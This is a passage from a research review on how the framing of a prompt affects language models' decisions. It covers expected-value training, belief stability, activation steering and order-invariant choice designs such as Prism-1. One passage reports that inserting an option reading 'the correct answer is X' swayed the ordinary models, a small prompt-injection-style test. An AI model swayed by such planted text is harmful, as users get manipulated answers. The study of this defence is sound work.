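We can't tell how much of the improvement came from naming expected value, because no prompt let the models reason without naming it. The two ratio framings offer a partial test, because even their plain prompts included a short statement of the principle, telling the model to choose the lower expected cost or the higher expected reward. If models made fewer mistakes in those framings, that would be some evidence that the statement helps, although ratios may also be easier to use than sums of money. The published results combine all eight framings, so they don't show whether models made fewer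 mistakes with the ratios.

### New subjects and new framings

To test whether the training had taught a general skill, the researchers held out five subjects completely: wildfires, gamma rays, room occupancy, online purchases and heart disease. They also trained eight versions of each model in each style, leaving two of the eight framings out of each version's training. In half of the versions, the two missing framings made up a whole class, such as betting and trading. In the other half, they came from different classes, so the model had still trained on a framing closely related to each.

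After short-answer training, the skill carried over well to new subjects. Five of the six models had error rates on new subjects within 3 percentage points of their rates on familiar ones, and the sixth made fewer mistakes on the new subjects.

Every model made more mistakes on framings it had not been trained on, and more still when the whole class of framings was new. Written-calculation training beat short-answer training in all but one comparison. On new classes, however, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse after written-calculation training than they had before training, when given the step-by-step prompt.

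That is a serious weakness if the aim is invariance. Suppose a model has steady beliefs and chooses wrongly 2% of the time in a familiar framing and 30% of the time in a new one. Its choices in the two framings would conflict 28% to 32% of the time, depending on how often the mistakes coincide. The model's accuracy in the familiar framing would do little to help a user who phrased the question the new way.

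One likely reason for the weak transfer is that the training prompts were too uniform. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) trained models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training prompts always called the moves up, down, left and right. When a new prompt called them 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead, the models' success rate fell almost to zero. When the researchers accepted the old names, the models scored about as well as in training, which showed that they could still solve the puzzles but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed. Giving the moves random names in each training example largely fixed this.

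Yamin and colleagues also used one fixed template for each framing, and the sure amount was always 100. In the intervention framing, the possible loss was always 110, 120, 200, 600 or 1,100. A model trained only to give short answers could learn to intervene at almost any risk when it saw 1,100, without comparing the options. This habit would still work if the subject changed, but not in a framing with different numbers.

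The tests used the same five pairs of costs as the training, so they can't rule this out. A new pair would be easy to add. For instance, if a false alarm cost 100 and a miss cost 300, the threshold would be 25%, which no training example used. Models trained on written calculations would probably do better on a new pair, since their training included the arithmetic.

The training may also have been too short. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on written solutions to math problems, then tested it on graduate-level science questions. It answered 44.1% correctly before training and 46.8% after one pass through about 20,000 solutions. Eight passes through 2,500 solutions, which took the same number of training steps, raised its score to 59.9%. On a test of following instructions, the model did worse than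 before training after one pass through the larger set, but better after eight passes through the smaller one.

Yamin and colleagues trained their models for only two passes, so more training might have improved performance on new framings. But Ren and colleagues used long solutions with false starts and checks, which take a model longer to learn than a short, standard calculation. More passes over the same eight templates could also strengthen the habit that Lin and colleagues found.

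### Keeping the belief steady

A model can always act on its stated belief and still be inconsistent, because that belief may change with the prompt. Suppose a model estimates the student's risk at 5% when it sees only the evidence, and at 15% when the prompt also mentions the costs. It intervenes, which is right for a 15% risk, so the decision counts as coherent under the main measure.

Yamin and colleagues therefore measured this shift separately, and removed the part due to random variation with the formula

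excess shift = √(average shift² − shift expected from chance²).

If a belief moved by 20 percentage points on average and chance alone would produce 4.4, the excess over chance would be about 19.5. Under the plain prompt, the excess ranged from 16 to 24 points across the six models. With step-by-step reasoning or worked examples, it ranged from 10 to 27.

Reasoning was therefore much more reliable at helping the models act on their beliefs than at making those beliefs stable. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related pattern. In three comparisons, reasoning reduced the mismatch between a model's actions and the beliefs decoded from it by 37% to 44%, but the beliefs became more spread out over the possibilities.

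Short-answer training reduced the excess shift to between 2 and 12 points. The training transferred better to new framings than to new subjects, the reverse of the pattern for decisions. A new framing added at most 2 points to the shift, while a new subject doubled or tripled it.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that applying the costs is sensitive to how a problem is framed, whereas preserving the belief is sensitive to the problem's subject. They don't explain why. The models were trained to give their own earlier probabilities for loans, students and machines, but not for wildfires or gamma rays, so they may have partly learned what answers to give for the subjects used in training.

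Written calculations were less dependable for keeping beliefs steady. They helped the four smaller models, but the beliefs of Gemma 12B and Qwen 9B had been about as steady before training, with the step-by-step prompt. The method that best made decisions follow from beliefs was therefore not always the best at keeping those beliefs steady.

### Noticing that a cost is missing

In another experiment, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the problems and replaced each with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as a statement that the intervention takes 45 minutes. No threshold exists without both costs, so the correct response to these problems was to give a probability, identify what was missing and make no decision.

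Under the plain prompt, the untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11–43% of problems. Short-answer training raised this to 85% for Gemma E2B and at least 93% for the others. When both costs were present, these trained models still contradicted their own beliefs in 12–27% of decisions.

The researchers got better results by splitting the work between two models. One checked for missing costs and passed the complete problems to the other, which had been trained on written calculations. Five of the six pairs responded correctly to 88–99% of problems. Many questions people ask a chatbot leave out the stakes, so noticing that they are missing may be at least as useful as calculating correctly.

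### Would larger models need this training?

Yamin and colleagues' results suggest that training helps less as models improve, because the step-by-step prompt already brought the three stronger models close to coherence. They also switched off Qwen's built-in thinking mode so that all of its reasoning would be visible. Leaving it on might reduce mistakes even without training.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on similar problems without training them. The models had to decide, for example, whether to test a patient for kidney disease. Smolin and Wilder expressed the same probability threshold in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, they stated that figure, described a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that would win four points or lose one.

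Smolin and Wilder then estimated the probability at which each model switched from holding to acting. The weaker models switched at different probabilities depending on the framing. They also often bet only at a higher probability, which Smolin and Wilder acknowledge could be caution about risk. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the intended threshold, and the differences between framings largely disappeared in the strongest models. On problems of this kind, at least, coherence training would have little to correct in such models.

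Stronger models also seem to report their beliefs more faithfully. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for medical probabilities and, separately, for diagnoses. If a stated probability contains everything the model knows about a patient, adding the model's diagnosis should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. Adding the diagnosis reduced prediction error by about 5–6% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout, whose diagnoses therefore revealed more that its probabilities had left out.

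These results all come from problems with clear events, and Smolin and Wilder's problems also state the stakes. GPT-5's advice still changed with the wording in a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases, which gave the odds but not the payoffs. So a large model that handles every framing of the student's case might still be inconsistent about a settlement or a startup, and it isn't clear that training on problems with fully specified stakes would help.

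However, training may carry over better in stronger models. When Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the same solutions, the largest improved across a wide range of subjects, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse. Even training on a toy arithmetic game raised the largest model's score on a mathematics test from 77.8% to 91.5%. InternLM2.5, a bigger model that was weaker at reasoning, gained less than one point from the same training. So the poor transfer to new framings could be partly a limitation of small models.

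Training on calculated choices has also changed how a commercial model behaves in new situations. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained one version of GPT-4o to maximise its own payoff in simple economic games, and another to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Both versions and the untrained model then set prices in a market with one competitor. Switching from a prompt that encouraged collusion to one that stressed competition changed the untrained model's prices most and the second trained version's least. Those prompts gave the models different goals, so some change was reasonable, but the result shows that such training can make behaviour depend less on the prompt.

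Training a model to choose consistently may make it worse in other ways. Ren and colleagues found that training on long reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradicted themselves when asked the same questions repeatedly, but that models researchers had fine-tuned narrowly, to give them a trait to study, often did. That fine-tuning had different aims from Yamin and colleagues' training, but the result is a reason to test a model on unrelated questions after teaching it to be coherent about one kind of decision.

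## Training or building models so that wording matters less

Yamin and colleagues trained models to act on their own beliefs, but the models still made more mistakes when the framing was new. Other researchers have tried to reduce the effect of wording directly, by editing a model's internal activity while it answers, training it to answer a reworded prompt as it answered the original, or building it so that certain changes to the prompt cannot affect the choice.

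### Prompts that seemed to make framing worse

*Framing Matters* reports that existing methods failed to reduce framing sensitivity in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. Its benchmark contains 24,070 two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. The researchers reworded these in three ways:

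- Value-laden versions retell the situation so that it draws attention to one value, such as security or independence.
- Time versions stress the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other.
- Vivid versions describe one option as live action, so that "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading".

Each rewording was meant to favour the option the model had originally rejected. It changed the model's choice in 28.6% of cases for Llama, 21.9% for Mistral and 32.3% for Qwen. But plain paraphrases without this slant also changed between 11% and 23% of choices on average, depending on the model and the part of the prompt. Vivid wording had no more effect than these paraphrases, and only the value-laden and time versions had a clearly larger effect.

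Some rewordings also changed the facts. In one published example, an option to fund a community's "immediate needs" becomes an option to fund its "enduring needs". That is a different plan, so a model that switched its choice after the change would not violate invariance.

The researchers then tried two prompts from earlier work, an instruction to evaluate the options objectively and a request for a rationale before the decision. Both made the results worse. With the instruction to be objective, Llama's choices changed in 50.7% of cases, Mistral's in 52.3% and Qwen's in 53.1%. With the request for a rationale, Qwen's rate was 58.3%. A prompt that recast the decision in the third person did no better.

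These figures are suspiciously high. Two coin tosses disagree half the time, so at a rate of 50%, knowing a model's answer to one version would not help predict its answer to the other. Even adding random noise to the models' internal activity produced lower rates, of about 36%.

One possible explanation is that the prompts also changed the answers to the original scenarios, as the researchers observe. If they compared reworded scenarios with the prompt to original scenarios without it, the rates would include the effect of the prompt. Answers to the rationale prompt were also limited to 150 tokens (roughly 110 words), which may have cut some off before the decision.

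Results in the paper's appendix also contradict the conclusion that prompts don't work. The general instruction about values described earlier, when placed in the system prompt, lowered the rate of changed choices by 7.8 percentage points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen.

### Editing the model's internal activity

The researchers' own method, VALIGN, combines an instruction with changes inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which later layers use to produce the answer. VALIGN edits the hidden state at the end of the prompt, about two-thirds of the way through the layers:

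1. Ask the model what values it uses to make decisions, and record the hidden state. After some cleaning, this gives a "value direction", w.
2. Record how the hidden state changes when scenarios are reworded to be more or less vivid, or to stress the short or long term. Find the four directions, v₁ to v₄, that account for most of the change.
3. For each new question, add some of w to the hidden state h, then remove whatever lies along the four framing directions.

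In symbols, the edited state is

h′ = (h + αw) − Σ [(h + αw) · vᵢ] vᵢ

where α sets how much of the value direction to add.

A hidden state with only two numbers shows why removing a direction could work. Suppose the original wording produces (3, 2) and vivid wording produces (3, 5), so vividness changes only the second number. Setting that number to zero turns both states into (3, 0), and the model can no longer respond to the difference. But this also removes any useful information the second number carried, and it wouldn't remove the effect of a framing that changed the first number.

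Throughout, the system prompt tells the model to step back from how the situation is presented, including "its urgency, vividness, or emotional pull", and to let its core values guide it. This is close to a statement of invariance, so VALIGN is partly a principle prompt. The table compares it with the general instruction.

| Share of choices that changed | No correction | General instruction in the system prompt | VALIGN |
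|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN did best for all three models, but for Qwen it beat the instruction by less than a point. Most of the benefit of editing the hidden state appeared in Llama.

The parts of VALIGN also depend heavily on each other. When the researchers removed the instruction and kept the internal edits, the time versions changed 39.0% of Llama's choices, compared with 30.2% with no correction. When they kept the instruction and the value direction but stopped removing the framing directions, the rate was 45.6%. This makes it risky to rely on VALIGN for other framings. The researchers found the four directions using vivid and time wording, both of which were also in the test, and did not test gain and loss framings.

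On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, they report a fall from 86.1% to 38.2%. That result is hard to trust because the published breakdown for the uncorrected model adds up to well over 100%.

Greater consistency did not always improve decisions, because a model that judges by its own values does well only where those values agree with the right answer. In the role conflicts, which have a designated right answer, VALIGN lowered Mistral's accuracy on the value-laden versions by 18.8 points, to 42.1%. Llama's accuracy fell by 5 to 14 points, depending on the framing, while Qwen's rose by 1 to 17. In medical triage, accuracy rose slightly for all three models.

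### When any disturbance reduces bias

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested both prompts and internal edits, but scored them on different measures, so its results don't show which works better.

In their prompt for judgement biases, they told models to think carefully and decide only by the facts and expected outcomes. They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and counted an answer as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the same question without the biasing information. Across 30 biases, the prompt lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average. For framing, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 24.3%, which is still low. For hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue whatever comes soonest, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%.

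The prompt appeared to help most with opinion surveys, but the researchers shuffled the options as well as telling the models that they were in random order. The models had picked the first option 78% of the time, and their choices then seemed to depend much less on position. Shuffling alone could create that impression. Even if position never affected its answers, a model that always answered that living standards will "get better" would pick the first option every time if that answer was always listed first, and a third of the time if three options were shuffled.

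For the internal edits, Huang and colleagues gave the two open models pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut, and the other encouraged it to question the shortcut. The average difference between the resulting hidden states gave a "bias direction", v, and the researchers subtracted a multiple of it as the model answered:

h′ = h − αv

Using the learned direction reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%, but random directions worked about as well. In all eight combinations of model and type of bias, the difference between the learned direction and 100 random ones could have been due to chance. For Llama's judgement biases, for instance, the share fell by 12.1 percentage points with the learned direction and 11.1 with random ones.

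The models may have become too impaired to respond to the biasing information. In an early check, accuracy on ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, fell from 100% to 6.7% when α was 0.5. The largest reductions in Llama's biases needed an α between 1.6 and 3.0. The paper reports that Llama kept its abilities almost intact across 25 benchmarks with α at 0.1, but that setting reduced bias by only 5% to 9%. Qwen lost an average of 19 points on the same benchmarks when the edit targeted judgement biases.

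VALIGN passes this particular check. Random noise made the models in *Framing Matters* less consistent, so disturbance alone cannot explain VALIGN's gains.

### Training on pairs of prompts

Editing hidden states requires access to the inside of the model every time it answers. Consistency training instead changes the model once. Let x be a plain prompt, x′ a reworded version and y the answer that the model gave to x. Training then minimises

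−log P(y | x′)

which is small when the model is likely to give the same answer to the reworded prompt. A related version trains the model to have similar hidden states for both prompts.

In the friend's startup example from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a model that advises against investing when told of a 60% chance of a positive outcome would learn to give the same advice when told of a 40% chance of no positive outcome. Like Andrews's proposal to penalise different answers to reworded problems, this training does not require anyone to know whether the advice is right.

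The method still requires someone to decide which prompts are equivalent. The training data should also include pairs with similar wording but different meanings, such as a 60% chance of success and a 60% chance of failure. Without them, a model could learn to ignore the difference between positive and negative wording even where it changes the odds.

Someone must also decide which wording counts as plain. If the model is more cautious after the loss wording, treating the gain wording as plain would make it bolder overall, and the reverse choice would make it more cautious. In the 1,000/2,000 problem, this decision would set the model's attitude to risk by accident. If the gain version were plain, a model that took the sure 500 there would learn to take the sure loss too, while a model that gambled there would learn to gamble in both versions. Either model would satisfy invariance for that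 pair, but it might still treat risk differently in the next problem.

Training an attitude to risk directly would therefore make sense, as long as the training defines risk by final sums. A model that had learned to avoid losses could take the sure 500 in the gain version but gamble in the loss version, because gambling gives it a chance to lose nothing.

Evidence from a simpler kind of equivalence, between the same options in different orders, suggests that training may reduce inconsistency without eliminating it. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how the order of options affects models that choose without reasoning first, in tasks such as sorting customer messages by topic. The usual method is to list the options under letters and read off the model's probability for each letter.

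Teng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on 9,100 questions with the options in random order. The training target was the correct answer, whereas consistency training uses the model's earlier answer, but both methods train a model to ignore the order. Before training, shuffling the options once changed 20.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.9% of Gemma 4 12B's. One pass through the questions reduced the rate to about 7% for both models, and two more passes only reduced it to about 6%.

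### A choice that order cannot affect

Teng and colleagues therefore built a model, Prism-1, that never receives the order. It works as follows:

1. It reads the situation and the question once, along with a request to judge whether the candidate answer that follows is correct.
2. It reads each option separately, as though that option came directly after the question, with no access to the other options.
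3. It scores the option by how much more likely it is to answer "yes" than "no": s = log P(yes) − log P(no).
4. It converts the scores into probabilities by dividing eˢ for each option by the sum of eˢ over all the options.

Each score depends only on the question and one option, so shuffling the list or adding an option cannot change it. Suppose three options score 2, 1 and 0, which gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. If a fourth option also scores 0, the probabilities become 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The original options all lose probability, but the first is still e (about 2.7) times as likely as the second.

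This property, called the choice axiom, is a probabilistic relative of independence of irrelevant alternatives. People in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment were more willing to revise their choices to fit independence of irrelevant alternatives than to fit most of the other axioms. R. Duncan Luce proved in 1959 that a rule giving every option a nonzero probability can satisfy the choice axiom only if each option has its own fixed weight. Teng and colleagues conclude that a language model can guarantee both properties in a single pass only if no option's score uses information about another option.

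The table compares Prism-1 with the usual method after the same training, averaged over five sets of questions. The last column shows the share of questions where at least one of ten irrelevant additions changed the choice from one original option to another.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Changed by a shuffle | Can be moved by an added option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, letters | 80.4% | 77.8% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
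| Gemma 4 12B, Prism-1 | 79.5% | 79.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, letters | 77.9% | 74.3% | 7.4% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Prism-1 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 0% | 0% |

The guarantees barely reduced average accuracy, and Prism-1 was more accurate when an answer counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. It also resisted manipulation: when the researchers added an option with text such as "the correct answer is X", where X was wrong, none of Prism-1's decisions switched to X, compared with 3% to 55% for the other methods.

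Sorting the options alphabetically, a form of canonicalization, also keeps shuffling from affecting the answers. But reversing the sort from A–Z to Z–A changed 7–8% of the answers. The models were still sensitive to position, and alphabetical order determined which options benefited.

Prism-1 has drawbacks too. On a set of questions unlike those in its training, it was about 4 points less accurate than the usual method. It also can't compare options directly, so it suits questions like "Which department should handle this message?" better than "Which of these is the odd one out?" Its guarantee doesn't cover the description of the situation, which affects the score of every option.

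### Duplicated options

The choice axiom can itself give odd results when two options are effectively the same. Suppose someone is equally likely to travel by car or by red bus, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under the axiom, the car and the red bus must remain equally likely. All three options then have a probability of one-third, so the chance of taking a bus rises from a half to two-thirds.

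*Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (Ahmmed and Tuhin, 2026) proposes a different guarantee, that exact copies of an option split its original probability without changing the probabilities of the other options. The car would keep its 50% and each bus would get 25%. No model can satisfy both this guarantee and the choice axiom here, because the guarantee makes the car twice as likely as the red bus, while the axiom requires them to stay equally likely.

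Their method counts the copies of each option, including the option itself, and subtracts the logarithm of that number from its score:

adjusted score = s − log(number of copies)

Six identical options then have the same total weight as one. The method recognises copies by comparing the model's internal representations of the options, and it treats options whose similarity is above a threshold as partial copies. On one model, the average similarity was 0.93 between paraphrases of the same option and 0.46 between different options, just under the threshold of 0.50.

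In one example, a customer asks about the interest rate on a credit card. Laya, a small decision model, gave the correct category, card terms, a probability of 91% and the category for finding a cash machine 3%. Ahmmed and Tuhin then added five paraphrases of the cash machine category. The probability of the correct category fell to 17%, and that of the original cash machine category rose to 58%. If the paraphrases had been exact copies with the same score, the correct category would have fallen only to about 79% and still ranked first.

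Laya reads all the options together, so the paraphrases had changed the options' scores, and adjusting for copies at the end could not repair that. Over 100 questions, Laya's accuracy fell from 88% to 56% with five paraphrases, and the adjustment left it at 56%. Retraining Laya to read the options separately, as Prism-1 does, raised accuracy with the paraphrases to 74%, but lowered accuracy on questions without duplicates from 88% to 78%. The researchers avoided that loss by using the retrained version only when some of the options looked alike. The improvement was much smaller on messages from bank customers, from 69% to 72%.

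A version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters already reads options separately, but adding five paraphrases reduced its accuracy from 96% to 57%. The adjustment brought it back to 74%. In each new mistake, a paraphrase of a wrong answer must have scored higher than the right answer, although the original wrong answer had scored lower. Exact copies could not have caused these mistakes, because a copy gets the same score as the original. This is a clear failure of invariance, since only the wording of the option had changed. Prism-1 could fail in the same way, because its guarantee allows a new option to win.

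### Why gains and losses are harder

Neither design would guarantee consistent answers to the 1,000/2,000 problem. Prism-1 would make the same choice whether the sure option or the gamble came first, and Ahmmed and Tuhin's method would stop a second copy of the gamble from lowering the probability of choosing the sure option. But "gain 500" and "lose 500" are different texts that follow different starting sums. Both designs' scores would depend on that wording, and nothing would force the scores to match across the two versions.

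Scoring each option separately is compatible with expected utility, which values a gamble by its own outcomes and probabilities, regardless of what else is available. It is harder to make the score depend only on the final sums. A program can detect order and duplication without understanding the options, but it must interpret the problem to recognise that 2,000 − 500 and 1,000 + 500 are the same outcome. Giving the model only the final sums and their probabilities would guarantee invariance, but that would be canonicalization again.
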